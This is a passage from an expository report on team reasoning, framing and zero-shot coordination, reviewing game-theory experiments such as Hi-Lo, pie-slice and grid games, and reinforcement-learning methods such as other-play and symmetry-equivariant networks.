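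The third condition looks circular because it mentions the kind of reasoning it belongs to. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. A country commits itself by ratifying, but need not act until then. Likewise, a person can commit herself to mutually assured team reasoning on her own, but the commitment doesn't affect what she does until she has assurance about the others.

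Assurance can come from public promises or from experience. Where strangers regularly give each other directions, for example, people have reason to expect help from the next stranger they ask. Separately trained agents meeting for the first time have made no promises and share no experience, so their assurance has to come from something outside the encounter.

The two versions recommend different things when a partner is likely, but not certain, to be a team reasoner. If ω is 0.9 and u_F is −1, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates because the group's expected payoff is 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63, even though one player cooperates alone in 18 pairs out of 100. Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's demand for assurance amounts to requiring ω = 1, in which case his players defect and the group gets nothing. They never lose by trusting the wrong partner, but forgo most of what cooperation could have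 earned them.

### What the group is trying to achieve

In Hi-Lo nobody disputes what U should be, but when the players' interests conflict, premise 3 needs an account of what the group wants. Bacharach required at least that the group prefer one outcome to another if some member is better off in it and none is worse off. This doesn't tell the group how to weigh one member's gain against another's loss, and many authors, including Bacharach in his examples, fill the gap with the average or sum of the payoffs. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, use a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma to show where this can lead.

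| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The bottom-left cell has the highest average payoff, 2.5, so the team should have the column player cooperate while the row player gets 5. The column player gets nothing, although she could have secured at least 1 by defecting. Averaging also assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both players, which standard utility theory does not guarantee.

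Sugden argues that people team reason for mutual advantage, so no member should end up worse off for having done so. In a 2015 paper he proposed that every member must get more than she could guarantee herself alone, and that every member's participation must be necessary for this. In the lopsided game each player can guarantee herself 1, so mutual cooperation meets these conditions and the bottom-left cell doesn't. But in Hi-Lo neither player can guarantee herself more than 0, so both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) meet them. Gold and Colman conclude that this version of the theory no longer explains why people choose Hi.

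Karpus and fellow economist Mantas Radzvilas proposed a measure that avoids the problem by counting only the gain that all the players share. If two players could each guarantee themselves 0, an outcome that gives 3 to one and 2 to the other has a mutual benefit of 2. The team aims for the outcome with the most mutual benefit, which is (Hi, Hi) in Hi-Lo and mutual cooperation in the lopsided game.

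Agents trained on a single shared reward avoid most of this dispute, because an outcome that is better for one is better for all. The dispute remains when two cars from rival companies meet at a narrow gap, because each company would prefer the other car to wait.

### Ties that team reasoning cannot break

Premise 4 requires one combination that is better than all the others. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. If the agents number the levers, nine combinations tie for best, from "we both pull lever 1" to "we both pull lever 9". The argument therefore yields no conclusion, and Gold and Sugden deliberately leave open what team reasoners should do in such cases. If each agent picks any of the nine best levers, the pair does no better than agents trained separately by self-play.

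If the agents' frame groups the levers by payoff, they can rank their options as a pair. The single best option is for both to pull the odd lever, so team reasoning selects it, which best-reply reasoning could not do. Without the odd lever, the nine remaining levers are identical, and the agents can't describe any combination more specific than "we each pick a lever". Team reasoning then doesn't improve their one-in-nine odds of matching.

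### Rival explanations

Cognitive hierarchy theory covers accounts in which players reason to different depths, as in Bacharach and Stahl's model. In the usual version, level-0 players choose among all the options at random, and few people reason beyond level 2. A level-1 player in Hi-Lo chooses Hi because it is the better bet against a random partner, and a level-2 player follows her, so neither has to ask what "we" should do.

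Gold and Colman reply that this may describe what people do, but doesn't make it rational. A level-1 player treats a thinking partner as if the partner were tossing a coin, and players' beliefs about how deeply others reason will often be wrong. This objection matters for a theory of rational choice, but an engineer could be content with any rule that reliably leads to Hi. The usual version also has a practical weakness. In the lever game, a 1.0 lever is the best reply to a partner who pulls at random, so a level-1 agent pulls one and usually fails to match its partner. Bacharach and Stahl avoided this result only by changing what level-0 players do.

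Zachník (2021), in *Epistemic Foundations of Salience-Based Coordination*, sees cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning as complementary. On this view, players reason as a team when they take each other to be equally capable, and in levels, as cognitive hierarchy theory describes, when one thinks the other reasons less deeply.

The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed the theory of virtual bargaining, in which players ask what they would agree to if they could negotiate. If the answer is obvious, they act on it without negotiating. Two Hi-Lo players would plainly agree on Hi. Gold and Colman object that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, borrowing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point about social contracts. A player has no more reason to expect her partner to keep an imaginary agreement than to expect him to choose a conspicuous option.

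The objection is fair, but a virtual bargainer could answer it by assuming common knowledge that both players reason this way. Team reasoners make the same kind of assumption in premise 2. Both theories then explain the choice of Hi, but neither explains how strangers come to know that they reason the same way.

### What the experiments found

Almost everyone chooses Hi in plain Hi-Lo, so it can't distinguish the theories. In the version that Bardsley and colleagues ran, 54 of 56 people chose Hi. They therefore also ran games in Amsterdam and Nottingham for which the theories predict different choices. In one, two players had to match on one of four options, three worth 10 and one worth 9, with no labels or positions to tell the three 10s apart. As in the lever game, a level-1 player picks one of the better-paid options, but a team reasoner chooses the 9, because two players who each pick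 a 10 average only about 3.3.

The Amsterdam results supported team reasoning and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Karpus and Gold report a possible reason for the difference. Participants also answered questions in words, which involved finding the odd one out in Amsterdam and left more room for choosing favourites in Nottingham. They may have carried these habits over to the number questions. Bardsley and colleagues concluded, partly from questionnaires, that how players reason depends on the context of the decision. This makes it risky to generalise from either city, and it would be a problem for any theory in which each person has one fixed way of reasoning.

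The economists Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden later ran a similar contest with 11 games. In each game, a pie was cut into three slices and two players had to choose the same slice. Two slices were mirror images or paid the same, so the experimenters expected team reasoners to choose the third. Here are five of the games, with payoffs to the two players.

| Two interchangeable slices | Third slice | Chose the third slice |
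|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 9, 10 and 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |
| 9, 11 and 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 86% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |

The third slice was the most common choice in seven of the 11 games, and cognitive hierarchy theory could explain the other four. The last row is a lever game with three levers. Two players who both chose the third slice would have got 9, compared with an average of 5 from picking one of the other two, but fewer than one in five players chose it.

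Faillo and colleagues suggested that some people want what is best for the group but overlook how likely the players are to match. Karpus and Gold offer another explanation, based on the measure of mutual benefit. The team first discards any outcome if everyone would prefer another, and only then looks for something unique among the rest. This accounts for 10 of the 11 games. But a team that reasons this way would first discard the 0.9 lever, because both players would rather match on a 1.0 lever, and would then have to guess among the other nine. Whether team reasoners pull the 0.9 lever therefore depends on whether they consider the chance of matching before or after they decide what they want.

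All these experiments infer team reasoning from choices that other theories can also explain. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) looked for more direct evidence. If people make these choices because they think as "we", then those who identify more with their partner should more often choose what team reasoning recommends. Cognitive hierarchy theory does not predict this.

In their first experiment, 632 British and American students played online for small sums of money. Each question showed six cards with points on the front, such as five 10s and a 9, and a hidden pattern on the back. Partners scored only if they chose the very same card, and the computer shuffled the positions separately for each partner. Half the participants went through several steps meant to make them think as "we". They counted words like "our" in a text, had a partner of the same nationality and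 political preference, and would win or lose a bonus together. The other half read about "they" and drew for the bonus separately. Afterwards, participants chose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed how close they felt to their partner.

The preparation had no clear effect on closeness or choices. Closeness averaged 3.28 in the "we" group and 3.12 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. The two groups made about the same number of team-reasoning choices, 4.8 and 4.9 out of ten. Across all participants, however, those who felt closer to their partner made more such choices. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation.

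For the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend. Some played 20 questions with the friend and others with a stranger. The analysis left out eight people who turned out to know their "stranger".

| | Playing with a friend | Playing with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness | 4.53 | 2.20 |
| Team-reasoning choices, out of 20 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Correlation between closeness and those choices | 0.07 | 0.25 |
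| Share whose overall pattern of choices fitted team reasoning | 21% | 46% |
| Questions on which partners matched, out of 20 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but they didn't make significantly more team-reasoning choices or match more often. Among strangers, closeness was again linked to team reasoning. Thom and colleagues sorted people by their overall pattern of choices only after seeing the data, and within each condition the people whose pattern fitted team reasoning did not report significantly more closeness than the rest. The study gives modest support to the idea that strangers who identify with each other reason as a team. It doesn't show that making people identify with a partner changes how they reason, since one attempt to raise closeness failed and the other raised it without significantly changing the average number of team-reasoning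 choices.

A rival theory could reproduce the choices by assuming that level-0 players are drawn partly to high payoffs and partly to odd ones out, but Thom and colleagues see no obvious reason why this would make the choices depend on closeness. People also don't seem to have expected similar partners to choose as they did, since the "we" group in the first experiment rated their partners as more similar to themselves but chose no differently. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) also found no single effect of closeness on pure coordination.

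Friends seem to have approached the game differently from strangers. Their choices followed whether they thought their partner cared about matching or winning the most points, not how close they felt. But participants' guesses about what their partner cared about did not correlate positively with the partner's own answers, even among friends.

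## Whether a frame can be chosen

Thom and colleagues could not reliably change how people reasoned by bringing them closer to their partners. Theorists disagree about whether a player can change her own frame at will. If she could, for example by adopting the we-frame or by sorting levers by payoff when the game required it, strangers who see a problem differently could coordinate just by choosing their frames well.

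### Three steps from noticing to acting

In the 2014 paper that derives the threshold for ω, Gold divides framing into three steps. A person must notice a feature of her situation, consider it relevant to her choice, and then act on it.

Gold's example is a shopper facing a crate of apples and a crate of oranges. She could distinguish every orange by its place in the crate, but she normally sees just two options, an apple or an orange. If she notices that one orange is in the top left corner, she dismisses this as irrelevant. Country of origin is different, because in the 1980s many people cared whether their oranges came from South Africa. A shopper might buy South African oranges because she hadn't read the label, or because she had read it and thought origin didn't matter. She might also think it mattered and buy them anyway, through a mistake, weakness of will or a decision not to act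 on that reason. Noticing a feature, judging its relevance and acting on it also affect one another, since shoppers who already avoid certain suppliers are more likely to look for the label.

In team reasoning, a player first notices that she and her partner could act together. She then comes to see the pair as an agent whose goal gives her a reason to act, a step called group identification. Finally, she reasons as a member of the pair and does her part.

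Bacharach thought that psychological processes carry a player from each step to the next. In one of these, which he called affiliation, a person who is already thinking about some group comes to think of it as "us". In the simplest version of his theory, everyone who identifies with a group team reasons. Bacharach conceded in a footnote that some people may not, in which case ω is the probability of identifying multiplied by the probability that identifying leads to team reasoning. If 80 per cent of players identify with the pair and three quarters of those team reason, ω is 0.6. That is below the threshold of 2/3 that applies when u_F is −1, so a team reasoner should defect even though most players identify with the pair.

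On Bacharach's view, a player can't reason her way into a frame, because she needs a goal to reason from and her goal comes with her frame. So she has no neutral standpoint from which to compare frames. Bacharach suggested elsewhere that a complete theory of rational choice would say whether particular framings are rational, but Gold points out that such a theory would need a richer idea of rationality than finding the best means to an end.

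Sugden treats both gaps between the steps as decisions. A player who sees a problem as one for the team must still decide whether to endorse team reasoning. She might decline even if she is sure that the others will do their parts, or she might endorse it without being sure that they will. Sugden doesn't think she can justify the decision by its results. Like Bacharach, he holds that every goal is the goal of some agent, so nobody can compare results before settling who the agent is. Similarly, he says that whether oranges from two suppliers are the same good depends only on whether shoppers take them to be the same. Gold notes that most work on framing assumes that a decision has a correct frame, although there is no theory yet of how to find it.

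### Hurley's proposal

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a player could choose a frame on the basis of its results. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), she argues that a person can judge consequences against a goal without assuming that the agent is always an individual. Units of agency can overlap, since the same person can act alone, as half of a pair or as part of a larger group. She therefore faces the question of which unit should operate. In *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, Hurley argues that taking part in a collective unit can be rational in both Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma. An individual can see that a pair she belongs to can bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. She should therefore choose the unit that best realises her goals, which she sets "according to one's substantive goals and ethical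 views".

In a later handbook chapter, Gold finds problems with both of two possible readings of Hurley. Hurley might mean that a player should judge the units by her goals as an individual. But if both individuals and groups can be agents, it is unclear why the individual's goals should decide, a point Gold takes from Nicholas Bardsley. Or Hurley might mean that morality sets goals that hold for every unit. Since thinking usually happens in individual heads, each individual's ethical views would then determine those goals, and privileging the individual would again need a defense.

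The objection matters little in Hi-Lo, where the individual and the pair rank the outcomes in the same way, but it is more serious in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With Gold and Sugden's payoffs, a player gets 8 if both players act as a pair, 6 if neither does, and 10 if only her partner does. She does better if both act as a pair than if neither does, but if his choice of unit doesn't depend on hers, she serves her individual goals best by staying out of the pair whatever he does. She reaches Hurley's conclusion only by giving weight to the pair's goals, which is the point in dispute.

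The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and David Gauthier have also held that it is rational to identify with a group or to cooperate, but Gold reports that both admit they lack an argument for this view. She concludes that if team reasoning is rational, it is not rational merely as a means to an end.

Agents that share a single reward are in the same position as the players in Hi-Lo. Hurley's test works for them because they have only one set of goals to apply. By that test, each agent should act as part of the pair, but the test doesn't determine whether they should sort the levers by payoff.

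### Reframing on purpose

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that people can reframe decisions deliberately, and that doing so can be rational. Most decision theorists hold that the way a person describes an outcome should not affect how much she values it. By this standard, shoppers who prefer meat labelled "75% lean" to the same meat labelled "25% fat" are making a mistake. In experiments of this kind, people usually don't notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, and they give up their preference when somebody points it out.

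Bermúdez defends people who know that two descriptions fit the same outcome and still value it differently under each. Macbeth would rather take the throne bravely than back down, but would rather keep faith with King Duncan than murder a guest. He knows that taking the throne and murdering Duncan are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In his view, different descriptions reveal different reasons, and a person facing a complicated decision ought to consider all of them.

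Reframing can also help with self-control. Late in the evening, someone may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning. If she also prefers "having resisted temptation" to the drink, she can think of the morning in those terms and do what she most wants. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment by psychologists Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker, in which children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Children prompted to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and of pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, while those prompted to think about the taste and texture waited 5. This is good evidence that a frame changes behaviour, but the researchers chose the frames for the children.

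Bermúdez also describes how a player might reason her way from the I-frame to the we-frame. Two people stuck in a snowdrift can each dig or stay in the car. Each would most like to stay inside while the other digs, then to dig together, then to dig alone, and would least like nobody to dig. Suppose one of them realises that she prefers digging together to digging alone partly because sharing the work is fair. By that standard, her favourite outcome is unfair, since the other person does all the work. This gives her a reason to think about what "we" should do, and in the we-frame digging together comes first. Fairness matters in both frames, so she can use it to move from one to the other.

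If the argument works, it answers Bacharach's claim that a player has no standpoint outside her frames. But she might prefer digging together only because it is less work, not because it is fair. The argument also needs a value that players recognise in both frames and that favours one of them, and no such value favours sorting objects by colour over sorting by shape.

The psychologists Yi Yang Teoh, Ian Roberts and Cendri Hutcherson replied to Bermúdez that the environment severely limits how rationally people can select a frame. One such limit is lack of time. Their earlier paper *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson 2021) tested 40 students to see why framing effects grow stronger under time pressure. When the students had to hurry, their attention shifted strongly towards cues that predicted rewards and they cut short their search for other information, which together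 amplified the framing effect. A player with a few seconds to act may therefore adopt whichever frame the display makes easiest, even if she could have found another with more time.

### The regress

Players who could freely choose their frames would still have to choose the same one. Of Charness and Sontuoso's three objects, the lavender triangle stood out by colour and the diamond by shape. If both players see this, they have to match on one of two frames instead of one of three objects. If each picks a frame at random, they match half the time, compared with a third of the time if each picks an object at random.

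To do better still, the players need a way to single out one frame. One player might look for the frame that people notice first, and the other for the frame that is easiest to put into words. The players then have to match on one of these criteria too, and each attempt to settle the choice leads to another coordination problem of the same kind. Daskalova and Vriend (2021) point out in *Learning Frames* that in many games the best way for a player to sort her options depends on how the other players sort theirs.

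Players who can talk beforehand can stop the regress by agreement. If they have agreed to sort by colour, they both take the lavender triangle. But that agreement is useless if they later face three objects of the same colour. A more general agreement, such as "take the odd one out", doesn't settle the choice here, because one object is odd in colour and another in shape. A broader agreement covers more situations but leaves more room for players to apply it differently. This is a problem for zero-shot coordination, because the designers don't know which tasks their agents will face.

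The regress also stops if every reasonable way of comparing frames favours the same one. Suppose one ball in ten is red, the rest are blue, and the balls also differ in their faint scratches. Sorting by colour is the easiest frame to notice and put into words, and it gives players a sure way to match, so they don't have to agree which of these considerations matters most. Janssen's wooden blocks are a harder case, because the grain gives a surer match but the colour is easier to notice. Players can sometimes choose by payoff. If one frame lets a pair earn 0.9 and another only 0.11, choosing between the frames is itself a Hi-Lo game, and team reasoners will choose the first. But they can do this only if both frames have occurred to both players, which is the first of Gold's steps.

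### Learning which frame to use

Players can also come to share a frame by trial and error, without anyone having a reason to prefer it. Daskalova and Vriend built a model of this and fitted it to an experiment that Vriend published with Antoni Bosch-Domènech in 2013.

In the experiment, one player chose a row and the other a column in a 15-by-15 grid. Thirty cells, two in every row and column, paid each player 100, and the rest paid nothing. The researchers scattered the paying cells so that none stood out. In three of the four versions, they lowered one of the 100s to 46, 87 or 99. The lowered cell stood out, but it was not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could do better by moving to the 100 in the same row or column. If both players moved, they got nothing. Each session had 18 participants, who played 50 rounds with randomly changing partners and learned only their own payoffs.

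People barely got better at coordinating in the version without an odd cell. In the other three versions they improved over time, and they earned more by the end when the odd cell paid more. Most of the difference in earnings between these three versions came from changes in what people chose, and the rest came from the change in the payoff itself.

Daskalova and Vriend's simulated agents could look at the grid in four ways. For a player choosing a row, these were:

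- **No distinctions:** all 15 rows form one category.
- **Odd row:** the row with the odd cell is one category, and the other 14 rows are another.
- **Odd row and its alternative:** the row that holds the other paying cell in the odd cell's column becomes a third category, which leaves 13 rows in the last one.
- **Every row:** each row is its own category.

Each frame and each category has a strength, a number that reflects how successful it has been so far. In every round, an agent takes the following steps.

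1. It chooses a frame at random, with stronger frames more likely. The probability of choosing frame j, which has strength s_j, is e^(βs_j) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the frames.
2. It chooses a category within that frame by the same rule.
3. It picks a row from that category, with equal probability for each row.
4. It receives a payoff π and updates the strengths of the frame and the category it used:

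new strength = (1 − α) × old strength + α × π

The parameter β determines how strongly an agent favours what has worked, α determines how much the latest result counts, and the third parameter is the strength that everything starts with. Daskalova and Vriend rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and tried 1,331 combinations of the three parameters to find the one that best reproduced people's average payoffs in each round. The best fit had a starting strength of 0.1, a β of 5 and an α of 0.7.

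These values make agents learn and forget quickly. Suppose an agent tries one of the four frames and earns 0.87. The update rule raises the strength of that frame from 0.1 to about 0.64, which raises the chance that the agent uses it in the next round from 25 per cent to about 83 per cent. If the agent uses it again and earns nothing, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

The model reproduced the main patterns in the data. To test whether the frames were responsible, Daskalova and Vriend fitted the same learning rule to agents that chose among the 15 rows. The best-fitting agents learned nothing and chose at random. When they fitted this simpler model only to total payoffs, its agents learned to coordinate, but equally well with or without an odd cell.

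### Coarse and fine categories

Before running the model, Daskalova and Vriend calculated the most two players could expect to earn with each pair of frames. The table gives the results for the version in which the odd cell pays 87.

| | No distinctions | Odd row | Odd row and its alternative | Every row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No distinctions** | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| **Odd row** | 13.3 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
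| **Odd row and its alternative** | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Every row** | 13.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table assumes that the players find the best combination once they have their frames. Under that assumption, the frame that separates every row never does worse than another frame, whatever frame the partner uses, so a player who went by the table alone might stop the regress there and choose it. But two players who tell every row and column apart have 29 equally good combinations to choose from, and the table doesn't show which one to use.

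In all three versions with an odd cell, the simulated agents used the two middle frames more over time, and the coarsest and finest frames less. An agent that separates every row has 15 categories to test and needs many rounds to find out which ones earn points, while an agent with two categories learns their value quickly. But large categories make it harder to coordinate, since two players who both choose "one of the other 14" will probably miss each other. The best frames for learning therefore had few categories, one of which contained a single row. When the odd cell was worth 99 points, the agents ended up using the two-category frame slightly more than the three-category one, because distinguishing the alternative row could gain them only one more point.

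The experiment recorded which rows and columns people chose, not how they thought about them, so the model shows only that these frames would explain the choices. Daskalova and Vriend also judged the model on the same data they used to fit it. They decided in advance which features the agents could perceive, and the agents started with all four frames and could not invent a fifth. The model therefore describes how payoffs select among frames the agents already have.

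Learning also doesn't guarantee that one group's habits will fit another's. The odd cell has two better neighbours, one in its row and one in its column, and sessions varied in which one people reached more often. Suppose one group always plays the 100 in the odd cell's row, and another always plays the 100 in its column. A row player from the first group and a column player from the second would meet at the odd cell and get 87 each. A row player from the second group and a column player from the first would both move away from the odd cell and get nothing. The cross-play score of the two groups would therefore be 43.5, although each group earns 100 when its members play each other. All these players could be using the same three-category frame, so a shared frame is not always enough.

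### Who settles an artificial agent's frame

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what goes on inside one person. An artificial agent's frame, though, may depend on several people and processes, and much of it may be in place before the agent meets a partner.

Developers make the earliest choices when they decide how to encode the agent's inputs and actions. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap, and one car's software records compass headings while the other's records only positions relative to the car itself. The first car can follow the rule "the northbound car goes first", but the second cannot represent it, however well its developers train it. The encoding of actions matters too. An agent with a numbered output for each lever can learn to favour number 4, which does not help it coordinate with an agent it has not trained with.

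Training then determines which of the available distinctions affect what the agent does. Developers choose the reward, the data and the training partners, but usually nobody chooses the resulting frame, just as nobody chooses which lever a pair settles on in self-play. Training resembles the psychological processes in Bacharach's theory in that the agent doesn't decide what to treat as relevant. Developers can influence the frame indirectly by choosing a training method that makes some distinctions useless.

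If the agent runs on a language model, whoever writes its prompt, whether the company that deploys it or the person who uses it, can also influence its frame. The prompt might describe a task as "yours" or as one that "you and your partner" share, or list objects by colour and leave out their shapes. Such wording could shift an agent's choices much as Charness and Sontuoso's slider questions shifted people's. But each agent has its own prompt, and one deployer may not know what the other has written. Choosing the wording is then a coordination problem between the deployers, though they can contact each other beforehand.

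An agent can partly choose its frame during an interaction if it can adapt to what happens, which an agent with a fixed policy and a single move cannot do. An agent that meets the same partners repeatedly could come to favor the frames that earn higher payoffs, as Daskalova and Vriend's agents do. A language-model agent could write out several descriptions of a problem before settling on one, which is the closest parallel to the deliberate reframing that Bermúdez describes. In each case, the agent can choose only among the distinctions that its encoding allows, and its training shapes how it chooses. Its partner may also be adapting, and two agents that change their choices at the same time can fail to coordinate, like the row and column players who both move away from the odd cell.

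## Learning rules that ignore arbitrary labels

Developers who have no way to agree on how to number ten levers can still agree on a training method whose result doesn't depend on the numbering. Reinforcement learning researchers have proposed several such methods since 2020. Each tries to stop an agent from relying on distinctions that an unfamiliar agent may draw differently, and each involves a tradeoff.

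### How chance settles a convention

In the lever game, pulling a lever is worth its reward multiplied by the probability that the partner pulls it too. Suppose two agents begin self-play by pulling each lever about 10 per cent of the time, but their random starting values put lever 4 at 10.5 per cent. Lever 4, which has a reward of 1.0, is then worth 0.105 to each agent, and the other levers with that reward are worth about 0.1. Training makes both agents pull lever 4 a little more often, which raises its value further, until they pull nothing else. Another pair that starts out slightly more likely to pull lever 7 ends up pulling only lever 7.

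In some games, players who fail to match are penalized as well as missing the reward. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) describes a three-action game in which both players receive the same payoff.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

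In self-play, two agents do best when both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, which gives a payoff of 2. If an agent trained to choose action 1 is paired with one trained to choose action 2, they get −2. If half of all training runs end each way, randomly matched agents average 0. Action 3 gives 1 whatever the partner does, but agents trained to maximise their self-play score don't choose it because they can get 2 with action 1 or 2.

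### What counts as a symmetry

Swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 for both players would not change this table. Such a swap is a symmetry, a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the problem unchanged. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with a goal in the middle. Mirroring the grid from left to right doesn't change the problem if the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped.

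Formally, a symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling that satisfies three conditions for all states s and s′, actions a, observations o and agents i:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the same actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities;
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s), so the rewards are the same;
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i), so each agent observes the same things with the same probabilities.

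In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, so there are 9!, or 362,880, of them. Swapping the 0.9 lever with a 1.0 lever is not a symmetry, because it changes the rewards. In Hanabi, the five card colours are interchangeable, which gives 5!, or 120, symmetries. The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, because players must play each colour in order from 1 to 5.

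A symmetry can also relabel a policy. If π always pulls lever 4 and φ swaps levers 4 and 7, the relabelled policy φ(π) always pulls lever 7. A policy is *equivariant* if no symmetry changes it. Both "pull the 0.9 lever" and "pull any lever at random" are equivariant, so equivariance alone doesn't make a policy good.

### Other-play

Self-play trains a pair of policies for the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play, the rule that Hu and colleagues proposed, replaces this with the average score when the partner's policy is randomly relabelled. If Φ is the set of symmetries, the objective is

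J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

The training program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. In Hanabi, a card that one agent sees as red may look blue to the other. The agents can't build a private code in which "blue" means "play your second card", because the colour that one agent sees as blue can look different to its partner from game to game.

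In the lever game, suppose both policies always pull lever 4. The relabelled partner pulls each of the nine 1.0 levers equally often, so the pair matches one time in nine and scores 0.11 on average. If both policies pull the 0.9 lever, the pair scores 0.9 even after relabelling, because no symmetry moves that lever. Other-play therefore selects the 0.9 lever.

A learning program could miss this maximum. If both agents pull the odd lever with probability p, their other-play score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 0.11 at p = 0, falls just below 0.10 near p = 0.11 and rises to 0.9 at p = 1. An agent that starts with equal odds on all ten levers has p = 0.1, slightly below the minimum, so a program that takes only small uphill steps could end at p = 0 with a score of 0.11. (This calculation is original to this report.) In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, other-play agents did learn to pull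 the odd lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with partners they had not trained with.

In early Hanabi experiments, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when agents also practised predicting whether their own cards were playable. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

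However, relabelling doesn't remove every private code. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are shuffled, because it doesn't depend on which colour the agent names.

Other-play rewards agents for treating symmetric situations alike but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that does. It runs a trained network on every relabelled version of its input, undoes the relabelling on each output and averages the results, which makes the network equivariant. Developers can apply this step after training, even to an agent that someone else built. On Hanabi, agents that used ten of the 120 colour permutations averaged 16.08 in cross-play, against 15.32 for the original other-play agents. This difference is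 about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores.

### Other-play and Bacharach's principles

Other-play and Bacharach's theory lead to the odd lever in much the same way. Bacharach's rule of symmetry disqualification forbids favouring one of several equal-sized classes. In other-play, random relabelling takes the place of this rule, because an agent that always pulls lever 4 in effect chooses at random among nine interchangeable levers. Maximising the score takes the place of payoff dominance.

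The two differ on which features can single out an option. Suppose ten bottles are worth the same, and one is hock-shaped while the other nine are claret-shaped. Bacharach's players take the hock bottle if they notice shapes. Under the definition above, swapping the hock bottle with any claret bottle is a symmetry, because shape affects neither the rewards nor what happens next, and the relabelling can rename the shapes too. Hu and colleagues leave shared labels out of the problem, so agents trained with the full set of symmetries would match one time in ten.

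Bacharach's theory and other-play also differ in where the distinctions come from. In Bacharach's theory, each player notices attributes for herself, whereas in other-play a designer lists the symmetries before training. The list serves as a frame, because all agents trained with it ignore the same labels. A designer who was sure that other developers' agents could recognise bottle shapes could leave out the symmetries that rename shapes, and the agents could then learn to take the hock bottle. But if two designers use different lists, their agents are like two people who notice different things.

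### When several solutions survive relabelling

Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses other-play, another can do no better than use it too. Their proof assumed that only one policy achieves the highest other-play score. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that this assumption can fail. They first made the setting precise as a game between designers, the label-free coordination game:

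1. Each designer receives a copy of the same task with randomly shuffled labels.
2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm on that copy and trains a whole team.
3. Each designer keeps one member of the team and discards the rest.
4. The remaining agents perform the original task together, and every designer receives their score.

The label-free coordination problem is to find one algorithm that all the designers should use.

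Treutlein and colleagues then considered two agents that each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Renaming the levers doesn't turn one of these rules into the other, so other-play doesn't rule out either.

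An agent that repeats and an agent that switches will always miss each other after a successful first round. The table gives the expected total over the two rounds, assuming agents guess again if they miss in the first round.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeat** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Switch** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The agents must now coordinate on a rule, just as drivers must coordinate on which side of the road to use. In the experiment, separate other-play runs learned each rule about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why basic other-play agents scored about eight points lower in Hanabi with strangers than with their training partners.

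Treutlein and colleagues' solution is other-play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains many policies, scores them with a shared function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function is a neural network with fixed random weights that converts a record of play into a number once the labels have been removed. When each designer chose among 32 policies, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible score. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that this method is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem.

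They did not think this was a satisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because designers who share a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the setting was meant to rule out. The designers must now coordinate on a tie-breaker, which is the same regress that arises when players choose frames. A less arbitrary tie-breaker, such as a preference for simpler rules, would favour repeating.

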